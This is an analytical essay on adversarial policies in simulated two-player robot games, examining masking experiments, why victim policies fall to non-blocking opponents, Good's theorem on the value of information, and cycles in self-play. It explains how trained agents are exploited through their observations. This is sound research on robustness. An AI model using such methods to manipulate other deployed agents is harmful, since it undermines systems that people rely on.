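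The limp body is also a better reference point than the ordinary blocker, because neither it nor the adversary tries to block. In You Shall Not Pass, the replicators' adversary won 69.9% of games against the normal runner and 0.6% against the masked one, while the limp body won 1.2% against both. Replacing the limp body with the adversary therefore has a total effect of 68.7 percentage points and a controlled direct effect of −0.6. This comparison almost eliminates the direct effect and removes the 31 points that came from a blinded runner's trouble with real blocking. It is still unknown whether the runner would have fallen if it could have passed through the adversary's body.

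Random and limp opponents also won less than 1% of games in Sumo, but this is weaker evidence that the wrestlers can cope with strange opponents. A limp humanoid falls over at once, and a wrestler that falls over can't win, however confused its opponent is. An ant stays up more easily, so the result is somewhat stronger evidence in Sumo Ants, although the ant's opponent is also hard to topple.

The case is weaker in Kick and Defend, where random and limp goalies won 30 to 50% of games. Kickers may miss that often anyway, or an oddly placed goalie may disrupt their play even without being trained to. The adversary won far more, 93% against the middle victim, so strangeness could account for some of its success but not all of it.

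Gleave told Filan that the OpenAI team had tested one of the victims by pushing it with random forces, and that the victims coped well. This is evidence against a related suspicion, that the victims balance badly and fall at the slightest disturbance.

### Wins by default

The two games with the clearest results are also the two in which the attacker's side wins by default. The attacker can therefore win them just by giving the victim misleading observations that make it fail, so these games show the strongest effect of attacking through observations.

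The default also affects how to interpret the ordinary opponents' win rates. A limp blocker wins less than 1% of games, so nearly all of the ordinary blocker's 47% win rate comes from its actions. A goalie that does nothing can win between 30 and 50% of games, so the ordinary goalie's actions account for only part of its 80% win rate.

All this evidence concerns victims that lose by failing at a task, so the masking results don't show that an attack through the victim's observations would be as powerful against a goalie or a blocker. An adversarial kicker would have to score as well as confuse the goalie. Gleave had doubts about this, partly because, as he told Filan, reinforcement learning is generally poor at learning to do one thing after another. He also thought the game would probably end if the kicker fell over, so it might have to crouch on all fours while it confused the goalie.

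### The same test in other games

In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues repeated the masking test in all four robot games and in StarCraft II, a strategy video game. They tested the attack of Gleave and colleagues and a stronger one of their own, which trains the adversary to raise its own reward and lower the victim's. They set the entries that describe the opponent to zero instead of to a starting pose.

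| Share of games the victim won or drew | Earlier attack, normal victim | Earlier attack, masked victim | Guo and colleagues' attack, normal victim | Guo and colleagues' attack, masked victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48% | 97% | 26% | 98% |
| Kick and Defend | 45% | 97% | 14% | 94% |
| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| Sumo Ants | 91% | 95% | 86% | 87% |
| StarCraft II | 64% | 98% | 2% | 24% |

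Masking with zeros worked in both games with a default win, although there are reasons to think zero is a poor constant. If the zeros replaced the observed values after normalisation, they represented an average opponent, which would explain why they did so little harm.

The 97% in Kick and Defend is surprisingly high, given that kickers with normal observations lost 30 to 50% of their games against random and limp goalies in tests by Gleave and colleagues. Perhaps seeing those goalies also disrupted the kickers' play, in which case the observation route matters even without an adversary. But Guo and colleagues count draws together with wins, so some of the 97% may be games in which the masked kicker never scored.

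In Sumo Humans, the masked victims still lost about a third of their games to either adversary. Since they couldn't observe the adversary's pose, those losses must have come from contact, mistakes the victims made without useful input, or both. The mask reduced losses to the stronger attack by 14 points and to the earlier one by only 3, so observation seems to matter much less here than in You Shall Not Pass.

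In Sumo Ants, the adversary trained by Guo and colleagues learned to avoid losing by jumping to the ground before any contact, which the original rules score as a draw. This requires neither a confused victim nor a collision, so in mediation terms it belongs to the direct effect, and "direct" can't simply mean "physical". Guo and colleagues take the unchanged result under the mask (86% and 87%) as confirmation that the adversary is exploiting the rule. This is weak confirmation, because their measure counts a draw as a success for the victim and so doesn't separate draws from the adversary's losses. Their videos of the adversary jumping to the ground are better evidence.

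In StarCraft II, the same masked victim lost 2% of games to the earlier attack but 76% to the stronger one. The stronger attack therefore presumably wins largely by playing well or by some other means that the mask doesn't block. Guo and colleagues report no games between masked victims and ordinary opponents in this test, so their figures don't provide a controlled direct effect for any of the five games.

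### What contact adds

Physical contact is hardest to rule out as the cause of the victim's falls in Sumo Humans, where the first victim usually fell while tackling the kneeling adversary. A low, stable body is awkward to tackle, so a wrestler that charges at one might fall for purely mechanical reasons. A mask could prevent some of these falls, but only because a wrestler that can't find its opponent can't charge at it. A drop in the adversary's win rate would then show that the victim used its observation to aim the tackle, not that the adversary's pose had misled it.

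You Shall Not Pass is a simpler case because researchers have counted contacts between the players. In a later defense project, HumanCompatibleAI trained runners and blockers in alternating bursts, keeping one side fixed while the other learned, then played the trained runners and blockers against each other and recorded how often they touched. Some blockers won by tripping the runner, and their win rate depended on the number of contacts. Others won without touching the runner.

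When a blocker wins without touching the runner, almost the only explanation is that it influenced the runner through what the runner observed, for example by making it swerve. The runner could also have fallen by itself, but the original runner almost never does so against a limp blocker. This argument is weaker for the runners retrained in this project, because retraining may have made some of them fall more often unprovoked.

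The original adversary belongs in the no-contact group because it never touches the runner, so its pose can't merely be steering the runner into a collision. Other adversaries win by tripping the runner, and those trained against retrained victims often do so. The masking result therefore describes this adversary and doesn't hold for every policy that the same training method could produce.

*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) provides a different kind of support. If adversaries win by influencing the victim's actions through its input, training them to do that should help them win. Wu and colleagues built approximate models of the victim's network and of how its observations change from one timestep to the next. They gave the adversary an extra training goal of changing the victim's next action as much as possible while changing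 its observation as little as possible. They weighted this goal at each timestep by an estimate of how strongly the victim's action depended on the adversary.

The adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass rose from about 50% to about 60%. With fixed weights it stayed at about 50%, and with random weights it was about 40%, so the timing of the influence seems to matter. This evidence is indirect, because the victim's observation includes its own joints and contact forces, and an adversary could also meet the extra goal by touching the victim. Wu and colleagues don't separate this from other ways of influencing what the victim observes in this comparison.

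### Blinding the adversary instead

Bui and colleagues reversed the experiment by replacing the adversary's observation of the victim with zeros and leaving the victim's input unchanged. They mainly wanted to test their own attack, in which a second network learns to imitate the victim and predicts the victim's next move for the adversary. They also ran a cleaner test by blinding the ordinary opponents and two kinds of adversary that don't receive these predictions.

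| Share of games won by the opponent | You Shall Not Pass, normal | You Shall Not Pass, blinded | Sumo Humans, normal | Sumo Humans, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 38% | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| Attack of Gleave and colleagues | 56% | 48% | 22% | 0% |
| Attack of Guo and colleagues | 68% | 65% | 36% | 1% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker is useless without information about the runner, as expected for a player that has to intercept a moving target. The adversaries lose only 8 and 3 points without it, so most of their success must come from movements that hardly depend on the runner's position or actions. Even the 8-point loss may exaggerate how much the adversary uses its observation, because zeros are an unfamiliar input and could have disturbed its movements.

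This fits an adversary that wins by displaying a pose, but it doesn't by itself establish that the attack works through what the victim observes. An obstacle that trips whoever runs into it doesn't need to observe anyone either. The evidence against the obstacle explanation comes from the victim's side, mainly the adversary's 1% win rate against the masked runner.

Bui and colleagues credit the imitating network for their adversaries' strong results when blinded. This explanation is unnecessary in You Shall Not Pass, where adversaries without the network also kept most of their wins. It fits Sumo Humans much better. When blinded there, their two adversaries won 69% and 66% of games, down from 73% and 72%, while the adversaries without an imitating network won almost none. A kneeling wrestler apparently has to respond to its opponent to win, which is another sign that the attack works differently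 in Sumo Humans than in You Shall Not Pass.

The experiment adds no evidence about Kick and Defend. Bui and colleagues report wins, and wins plus draws, for five kinds of goalie in that game, and all ten figures are identical with and without blinding. Because the starting positions are random and each figure comes from 1,000 games, some figures would normally differ by a point or two even if blinding had no effect. Either the blinding never took effect in that game or the original row was copied into the second table by mistake.

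## Why the victim reacts to an opponent that does nothing to it

The runner in You Shall Not Pass gets past a limp opponent almost every time, but falls when an equally harmless opponent takes certain poses. Neither of the two proposed explanations is settled. Gleave suspects that the victim learned cues that help against ordinary opponents and overreacts when an adversary exaggerates them. The other explanation comes from HumanCompatibleAI's later defense project, which slides by Gleave and colleagues credit to Volodin and others. Volodin suggests that the victim never learned which of its network's inputs describe its own body, so its balance came to depend partly on the opponent's pose.

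### Cues that an opponent can exaggerate

Gleave explained his idea, which he called a best guess, to Filan with the example of a goalie. The direction a goalie faces predicts which way it will fall to make a save, so a kicker could learn to step the other way, which helps in ordinary games. An adversarial goalie can twist its limbs to make this cue much stronger than any ordinary goalie would, and the kicker may then react strongly enough to upset its own balance.

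The idea has a counterpart in image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the errors that attackers can provoke in image classifiers to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle. Training a classifier only for accuracy rewards it for using them. The goalie's direction would be a similar feature, except that a person can understand why it is useful, whereas Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans.

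Gleave and colleagues found some support for this in You Shall Not Pass. They retrained the runner against a random mix of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the ordinary blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. They suggest that the original runner may have used features that help against ordinary opponents but are easy to manipulate. If retraining made the runner rely less on those features, it would lose more often to ordinary opponents.

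Retraining can also damage a network in ways unrelated to cues, though the damage doesn't always appear. Guo and colleagues retrained a runner against a similar mix, using their own adversary. It then won 59% of its games against an ordinary opponent, down from 60%. But they played only 100 games per pairing, so they could easily have missed a loss of nine points.

If the cue is useful, other players of the same game should learn to rely on it too, and an adversary trained against one victim should also beat others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes an alternative from image recognition called "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one network's weights. An adversary that exploits such a bug should do much worse against another network.

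Guo and colleagues tested adversaries against players that those adversaries had not trained against. In Kick and Defend, the adversary from the earlier attack won or drew 83% of games against its own victim and 60% against another kicker. Their own adversary won or drew 91% and 70%. The drop suggests that the attack is partly specific to one network. The remaining success is only weak evidence of a shared cue, because even random and limp goalies win many games.

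### Balance that depends on the wrong body

The victim's network receives a list of numbers with no labels to distinguish, for example, the runner's own hip from the blocker's, so it has to learn from experience how to use each number. Volodin suggests that if the opponent's pose tends to vary with the victim's own pose in training, the network may come to use both for balance.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the runner leans by an angle $\theta$ and that the right correction is $-k\theta$, a push against the lean. The blocker's lean is $\phi=\rho\theta+\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is how closely the two leans go together and $\varepsilon$ is random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the network computes the correction as $-(a\theta+b\phi)$, its error is

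$$-(a\theta+b\phi)+k\theta=-(a+b\rho-k)\theta-b\varepsilon.$$

Setting $a=k-b\rho$ removes the first term for any $b$. The remaining error has a mean square of $b^2\sigma^2$, which is small if the blocker's lean stays close to its usual relation to the runner's. Training then pushes $b$ toward zero only weakly. An adversary can choose a lean $\phi$ far from the value that relation predicts, and the error grows in proportion to the difference.

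The two explanations differ in this example. In Volodin's, the best value of $b$ is zero because the runner already observes its own lean, so enough varied training should remove the dependence. In Gleave's, the opponent's pose helps predict its next move, so a runner that ignores it gives up an advantage. The victims' long training makes it somewhat less likely that they are only confusing the two bodies, though self-play may not have included the poses that would have exposed the confusion.

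In the replication, the masked runner got past a limp body as often as the unmasked one, so it doesn't need the blocker's current pose to balance, at least while the masked entries hold a typical pose. The replication's masked kickers failed against a limp goalie, but Guo and colleagues' masked kickers rarely lost to adversaries, so kickers in general probably don't need the goalie's pose.

A weaker version of Volodin's explanation is consistent with these results. The runner may balance well without observing the blocker's pose, yet unusual poses may still disturb its motor commands. The runner succeeds against random movement, so most unusual poses don't disturb it enough to matter. Under either explanation, the adversary has to find the few that do.

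### Whether more inputs make the attack easier

Researchers had argued that image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers. Gleave and colleagues expected a victim to be easier to fool when the adversary controls more of the numbers in its input, since each extra number gives the adversary another way to produce an unfamiliar combination. They compared Sumo Humans, where the opponent's position takes up 24 numbers, with Sumo Ants, where it takes up 15. As predicted, the adversaries won far less often in Sumo Ants.

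But ants are also steadier than humanoids, as Gleave acknowledged to Filan, so an ant could react just as badly to its opponent's pose without falling over. The comparison therefore can't decide between the two explanations, because an ant would stay on its feet whether it overreacted to a cue or had its balance slightly disturbed.

Filan suggested putting an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim, which would keep the victim unstable while giving the adversary fewer numbers to control. Gleave thought this would be interesting, but the released players included no such pairing, so it would have required training new victims. A simpler test would be to keep both humanoids, mask some of the 24 entries and train a new adversary against each version of the victim. Each version would also have to be tested against ordinary opponents, because a partial mask can itself weaken the victim.

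Gleave also suspected that the attack would be hard in very simple games where the opponent controls only its x and y coordinates. Lim and Soh (2022) later showed in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it can work when the opponent controls about that many numbers. In their simulation, a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a human moves on the other side of a road. Neither can cross, so the human can affect the robot only by being observed. The robot's input has just 12 numbers: the coordinates of the robot, the human, the two boxes and the cart, and how many boxes the robot and the human are each holding.

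Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human that moved at random, then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. With the random human, the robots earned close to the maximum reward of 6. Against some adversaries, their average reward dropped by as much as 126%. It could fall below zero because the robot receives a small penalty at every timestep. In a typical failure, the adversary loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

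A large number of inputs is therefore not necessary for this kind of attack, though it may still help.

### Irrelevant inputs that still matter

Lim and Soh's robot reacts to the position of a human on the other side of the road, which is hard to fit into either explanation. The human never affects the task, so the robot has nothing useful to learn from the human's position. The robot also has no balance to lose, since it moves by choosing one of four directions.

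The network would ignore the human if the weights on the inputs describing the human were zero, but Lim and Soh tracked these weights during training and found that they never reached zero. A network can also ignore an input if its later layers cancel out the effect, but that is harder to learn. When the human stands somewhere it rarely stood in training, the network can respond in almost any way, because training never corrected its response there.

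Lim and Soh tested this idea by making the human in training walk in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, so that it covered much more of its side of the road than before. Robots trained this way earned average rewards between 5.27 and 5.60 against every adversary in the test, about as much as with a random human. But their weights on the human's position still weren't zero. Lim and Soh suspect the robots had learned to respond correctly wherever the human stood, but they did not test this and call the mechanism unknown.

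The same gap in training may exist in the robot games. Self-play gave blockers a reason to stay upright, so the runner probably met few opponents that stayed on the floor and held poses. Gleave also told Filan that when his team began training the adversary from an ordinary opponent instead of from scratch, it didn't improve. Self-play had apparently reached a point where small changes to the opponent no longer exposed the victim's weakness, so the victim had no chance to unlearn it.

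Broader training could help under either explanation. It would teach a kicker how far to trust a cue and break any accidental link between the two bodies' poses. Lim and Soh's robots needed far less of this training than a humanoid would, because the human in their task could vary only its position on a small map. Lim and Soh doubt that training can cover every possible observation in a more complex task.

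### What happens inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 activations inside the victim's network at each timestep, 64 from each of two layers. They collected 20,000 timesteps of play against each opponent and used the games against one ordinary opponent to model normal activations.

Their model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. For a list of activations $h$, it gives the probability density

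$$p(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}w_k\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the data in cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread and shape. They chose 20 clouds after also trying 5, 10, 40 and 80. The lower $\log p(h)$ is, the less the activations resemble those from ordinary play.

The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent. The paper describes the activations from random movement as only slightly more likely, though Gleave told Filan that they were much more likely. Other ordinary opponents produced activations almost as likely as those from new games against the first opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those from random movement.

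This confirms that the adversary puts the network into an unusual state, but that alone isn't enough to make a victim fail. Random movement also produces an unusual state, and it hardly ever beats the runner. Some of the unusual activations could also result from the fall rather than cause it, because the network receives the victim's own joint positions too. Comparing only the timesteps before the victim starts to stumble would reduce this problem.

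A low probability is also consistent with both explanations. A familiar feature may have become far larger than usual, as Gleave suggests, or the network's activations may have formed a combination that never occurred before. Analyzing which activations changed, and in which direction, would be more informative than a single score.

Gleave and colleagues also mapped the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar data points close together. In Kick and Defend, the points for the adversary were separate from those for ordinary and random opponents and more widely scattered. The separation agrees with the mixture model, but the scatter is weaker evidence because t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve how spread out a group is.

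Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis and concluded that, in the robot games other than Sumo Ants, their adversary exploits a weakness similar to the one the earlier adversary exploited. This similarity would be easier to explain if each victim had one main weakness instead of many unrelated ones. But the two adversaries behave alike, so similar activations may only reflect similar inputs.

The attack by Wu and colleagues tests the victim's sensitivity more directly. It rewards the adversary for increasing

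$$\lVert \hat a_\nu-a_\nu\rVert_1-\lVert \hat o_\nu-o_\nu\rVert_1,$$

where $a_\nu$ and $o_\nu$ are the victim's next action and observation, and the hats mark what they would be if the adversary moved differently. The double bars add up the sizes of the changes.

The attack's higher win rate suggests that a small change in what the victim observes can sometimes cause a large change in what it does. Gleave's idea of a cue pushed to an extreme could still hold, because the formula penalises large changes in the observation only one timestep at a time, so the adversary can reach an extreme pose through many small movements. The result is compatible with both a steep reaction to a useful cue and a disturbance of balance.

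### Causal confusion

Policies that learn by imitation can also come to depend on the wrong inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that networks trained to predict an expert's actions from observations could perform worse when given more information, both in standard control tasks and in realistic driving. The networks learn to rely on inputs that correlate with the expert's actions, but those inputs may not cause the actions.

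*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a driving network that observes the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped, because that is usually true from one moment to the next in the expert's driving. When the network drives by itself, it may stop and never start again. Without the speed input, it would have to rely on something more useful, such as the traffic light.

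As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs matter. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), their method first learns policies for many possible causal graphs, which are hypotheses about what causes the expert's actions. It then tests them through targeted interventions, either by letting a policy act or by asking the expert. The mask is similar in that it removes an input to see whether the policy does better. But the masked victim learned to play while seeing the opponent's pose and lost that input afterwards, whereas a policy in de Haan and colleagues' method can learn without an input from the start.

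Recent work also finds that guiding a network towards the right inputs helps. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human experts looked and trained the network to focus on the same things. Its improvement over plain imitation was about 179% larger than that of other methods in Atari games, and 76% larger in a driving simulator. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) tested a situation closer to that of a harmless opponent, with six irrelevant cubes placed around a simulated robot during training and changed afterwards. A method designed to ignore such distractions succeeded in 82 to 96% of trials across the conditions tested.

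The comparison with imitation is limited because the runner, unlike an imitating network, experienced the consequences of its own mistakes in training. If the blocker's pose had often made it fall during self-play, the lost rewards would have trained it to react differently. This kind of confusion could therefore persist mainly in situations that self-play rarely produced. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that one earlier work instead attributes such failures in imitation to covariate shift, meaning that a policy meets different inputs in use than in training. That description also fits Lim and Soh's robot, which failed when the human stood in unfamiliar places.

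Changing the victim's input could help decide between Gleave's and Volodin's explanations. An experimenter could record the runner in mid-stride, hold the entries for its own body fixed, and gradually change one feature of the blocker's pose, such as its lean. If Gleave is right, the runner's motor commands should shift towards a dodge suited to an ordinary blocker, and the dodge should grow as the lean does. If Volodin is right, the commands should change as though the runner itself were leaning. Gleave and colleagues' masking experiment replaced all 24 entries for the blocker at once, so it couldn't show which happens.

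## Why the masked victim loses to ordinary opponents

The masked runner in You Shall Not Pass can still duck under an ordinary blocker's raised hand, but it doesn't know when to duck because it detects the blocker only when they collide, which is usually too late. This is the simplest explanation for why it wins only 22% of games against the ordinary blocker, down from 53%.

Masking should hurt a kicker less than the runner, because a kicker can shoot left or right at random and leave even a goalie that tries to make a save guessing. In the replication, however, the kickers' average win rate against ordinary goalies fell by 29 percentage points with masking, while the runner's fell by 24. Lack of information alone doesn't explain why the kickers' win rate fell more.

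### Missing information and a false constant

The mask removes information about the opponent, and it also makes a network that learned with that information act on a description that is false for most of the game. A player trained blind from the start would lack the same information, but it would have learned to play without it. Let $b$ be the win rate of such a runner against the ordinary blocker. The cost of the mask then splits into two parts:

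$$53-22=(53-b)+(b-22).$$

The first part comes from missing information and the second from the false constant. The masked runner is blind and wins 22% of these games, so the best possible blind runner would win at least that many and could win many more. A runner that had never seen a blocker might learn to take a wide path around the middle of the track, or to brace for a collision at any moment. The sighted runner had little reason to learn either.

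Nobody seems to have published a test of such a player in these games. Bui and colleagues' experiment with blinded opponents also used networks that had trained with sight. The closest result comes from *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of adversaries that observe only part of a game. In one setting, slightly restricting what the attacker observes appears to help it, which the paper attributes to the simpler input. *SUB-PLAY* also suggests masking inputs early in training. This result is only weak evidence about the size of $b$, because it concerns attackers in other games and a mild restriction, but it's a reason not to assume that every hidden number makes a player worse.

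In the replication, the mask did the runner no harm against a limp blocker, so most of its loss against the ordinary blocker is probably due to missing information. This evidence is indirect and doesn't rule out another cause, because the limp blocker rarely touches the runner. When an ordinary blocker shoves a masked runner, the runner's input combines strong contact forces with an opponent standing in its starting pose. That combination would have been rare in training, and the network may respond badly to it.

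In Kick and Defend, the evidence suggests the opposite. Masked kickers did about 54 percentage points worse against a limp goalie, mainly because of the constants. The constants could therefore account for the whole 29-point drop against ordinary goalies.

An experimenter could measure $b$ by repeating the original training with the runner's entries for the blocker frozen from the first timestep, then playing the result against the released blocker. Continuing to train the released runner with the mask on would take less compute and would let the network adjust to the constant. Until someone does this, the 31 points measure how much a runner that learned with sight loses when it is blinded, and a runner trained blind could lose a good deal less.

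### Good's theorem

Gleave and colleagues conclude more broadly from the masking result that observing more helps a player in harmless surroundings but also makes it more vulnerable to adversaries. They contrast this with an ideal Bayesian agent, for which information never has negative value, a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found an earlier version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

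Suppose an agent has to choose one of the acts $A_1,\dots,A_n$. It can choose now, or it can first make a free observation with possible results $e_1,\dots,e_m$. Write $P(e_k)$ for the probability the agent gives to each result, and $U(A_j\mid e_k)$ for the expected utility of an act given that result. An agent that chooses now has to settle on one act for all results. An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each. Good's theorem is the inequality

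$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_j U(A_j\mid e_k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k P(e_k)\,U(A_j\mid e_k).$$

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Schwarz summarizes the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. For each result $e_k$, the best act for that result does at least as well as the single act that is best without looking. Multiplying by $P(e_k)$ and adding up over all results keeps the inequality. The two sides are equal only if some single act is best whatever the agent observes.

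A penalty kick makes a convenient example, with invented numbers. A goalie dives left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. A shot to the side away from the dive scores 80% of the time, and a shot to the same side scores 20%. A kicker that doesn't look should shoot right, which scores with probability

$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2=0.56.$$

Now suppose that the goalie leans before diving, and that the lean matches the dive 90% of the time. A kicker that looks and shoots away from the lean scores with probability

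$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74.$$

Watching the goalie gives the kicker an advantage of 18 percentage points. The kicker then faces a new goalie that dives left and right as often as the old one but always leans the opposite way before diving.

| Probability of scoring | Always shoots right | Shoots away from the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Old goalie | 56% | 74% |
| New goalie | 56% | 20% |

The kicker that looks does 36 points worse against the new goalie than the kicker that doesn't. Good's theorem still holds because it compares expected utilities using the agent's own probabilities. Ahmed and Salow make the same point in *Don't Look Now*: a racing tip may mislead a bettor even if listening to it was the right decision beforehand. A kicker that knew about the new goalie's habit would shoot towards the lean and score 80% of the time.

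### Which assumptions fail for the victim

The theorem requires an agent that updates its beliefs correctly on what it observes and then chooses the best act. Skyrms points out that the agent must also be sure beforehand that it will do both. He gives the example of a compulsive loser, who should refuse free information because he draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act available.

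The victim is a fixed function from observations to motor commands. Training made those commands work well for the observations that ordinary opponents produce, and in that range the victim behaves roughly like an agent that updates and maximises. Outside that range, nothing ensures that its response is sensible. The kicker in the example makes a reasonable mistake by following a rule that used to work, but the real runner falls over in front of an opponent that isn't in its way, which is closer to what the compulsive loser does. Because the runner's weights never change, it will keep falling in the same way however many games it plays.

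The attacker also controls what the victim observes. An agent in Good's setting has probabilities for what it might observe and for what each observation means. The victim has no such explicit probabilities, but its training against ordinary opponents plays a similar role, because it determined which responses to a pose were rewarded. The attacker then chooses poses for their effect on the trained network, so they no longer mean what they did during training.

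A further assumption is that observing doesn't change the facts that determine whether an act succeeds. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The assumption holds fairly well within the masking experiment, because the adversary uses the same policy in both conditions and can respond only to how the victim moves. It fails if we include the adversary's training. The adversary learned those poses because the victim it trained against could see it, and it would have learned a different policy against a victim that was masked throughout.

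Good's theorem can also fail for an agent that reasons well, if the possible observations overlap. In an example by Ahmed and Salow, a clock has a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the hand down to three neighbouring positions, and the true one is always in the middle. If the hand is at an odd position, two of those three are even, so "even" seems more likely, and the reverse is true at an even position. Suppose someone can bet on odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. They should avoid looking, because after a glance they would always buy the losing bet. This exception doesn't apply to the runner, because its input gives the blocker's pose as exact numbers.

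Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) note in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* that a lone decision maker can always ignore what it learns, so extra information shouldn't hurt it. The mask makes the runner ignore the blocker's pose, and the masked runner wins 99% of games against the adversary. A runner that could tell the two blockers apart could use the pose against the ordinary blocker and ignore it against the adversary, getting the better win rate in both cases. The released runner had this information in its input but had never learned to use it that way.

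### When being informed hurts a rational player

In game theory, information can hurt a player even if everyone reasons perfectly. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell an example by Bruno Bassan and others. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets \$2. If they differ, the player who is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing.

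If neither player knows the colour, player 2 does best to name the opposite of player 1's guess, and each can expect \$3. If both know the colour, player 1 has to name it, because player 2 would otherwise name it and take the \$6. Player 2 then names it too, because contradicting a correct guess pays nothing. Each gets \$2, which is \$1 less than they could expect if neither knew the colour.

Information hurts both players in this game, even though neither makes a mistake, because it changes what each can expect the other to do. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) credits Abraham Neyman with the observation that a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know about it. *The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman, 1991) argues that the usual comparison is between the equilibria of two different games. It shows that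 if one player's information improves within a single larger game and everyone else's stays the same, that player can't end up worse off at equilibrium.

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, found examples in which information helps both players, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the other player, or harms both. *Positive value of information in games* later identified a class of games in which information helps everyone, those where a single combination of payoffs is best for all the players. Lehrer and Rosenberg state that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, getting more information can never lower a player's equilibrium payoff. Bassan and colleagues add the condition that the players share the same beliefs.

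Gleave and colleagues treat the robot games as zero-sum, so the strategic kind of harm can't explain their result. An equilibrium runner that could see its opponent would be guaranteed a win rate at least as high as any a blind runner could guarantee. The released runner falls short of this because it isn't an equilibrium policy. Gleave and colleagues infer this because the blocker's side gained 39 percentage points by replacing the ordinary blocker with the adversary, and at an equilibrium neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

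The two kinds of harm need different remedies. A player in the card game would benefit from publicly promising not to look, while the runner would benefit from responding better to what it sees. Masking its view of the opponent is a substitute for that improvement.

### A cycle of policies

The masking results also show that these policies can't be ranked from best to worst. In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the normal runner. A slide by Gleave and colleagues completes the cycle by showing the normal runner beating the ordinary blocker. This last result is weak, since the runner won only 52 or 53% of those games, and the replicators found win rates both above and below 50%.

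The cycle doesn't depend on that step. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines transitivity for symmetric games, in which both sides have the same options. If $u(\pi_i,\pi_j)>0$ means that policy $\pi_i$ beats policy $\pi_j$, a game is transitive if

$$u(\pi_i,\pi_j)>0\ \text{ and }\ u(\pi_j,\pi_k)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad u(\pi_i,\pi_k)>0$$

for all policies. You Shall Not Pass isn't symmetric, because runners only ever meet blockers. But it becomes symmetric if each side enters a team of one runner and one blocker, and each team's runner plays against the other team's blocker. The winning team is the one whose runner gets through more often. The four measured win rates then decide every match:

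| Winning team | Losing team | Difference between their runners' win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal runner, ordinary blocker | Masked runner, ordinary blocker | 53 − 22 = 31 |
| Masked runner, ordinary blocker | Masked runner, adversary | 99 − 22 = 77 |
| Masked runner, adversary | Normal runner, adversary | 99 − 14 = 85 |
| Normal runner, adversary | Normal runner, ordinary blocker | 53 − 14 = 39 |

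The winner of each row beats the winner of the next, and the winner of the last row beats the winner of the first. The smallest margin is 31 points, far too large to be due to chance.

Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because the real sports seem close to transitive. Professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. Gleave told Filan that before the project he would have called a penalty shootout mostly transitive, apart from details such as whether to kick left or right.

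### What the cycle means for self-play

Self-play assumes transitivity, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. In a non-transitive game, a player that beats the latest version of itself may not beat earlier versions, in which case it has not improved overall.

The four policies show how this could go wrong. Suppose training could produce only these two runners and two blockers, and each side in turn switched to its best reply. The best reply to the normal runner is the adversary, and the best reply to the adversary is the masked runner. The best reply to the masked runner is the ordinary blocker, and the best reply to the ordinary blocker is the normal runner. Each switch raises the win rate of the side that makes it by 31 to 85 points, but after four switches both sides are back where they started. Only a random mixture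 of policies on each side would be stable.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every strategy's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents. With $\phi(v,w)$ for how strongly $v$ beats $w$, this means

$$\int_W \phi(v,w)\,dw=0\quad\text{for every } v.$$

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a cycle, since each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other. The robot games evidently contain cycles too, but they also reward general skill, because a trained runner beats a flailing or limp blocker almost every time. A policy can therefore improve over a long period of self-play and still have a serious weakness.

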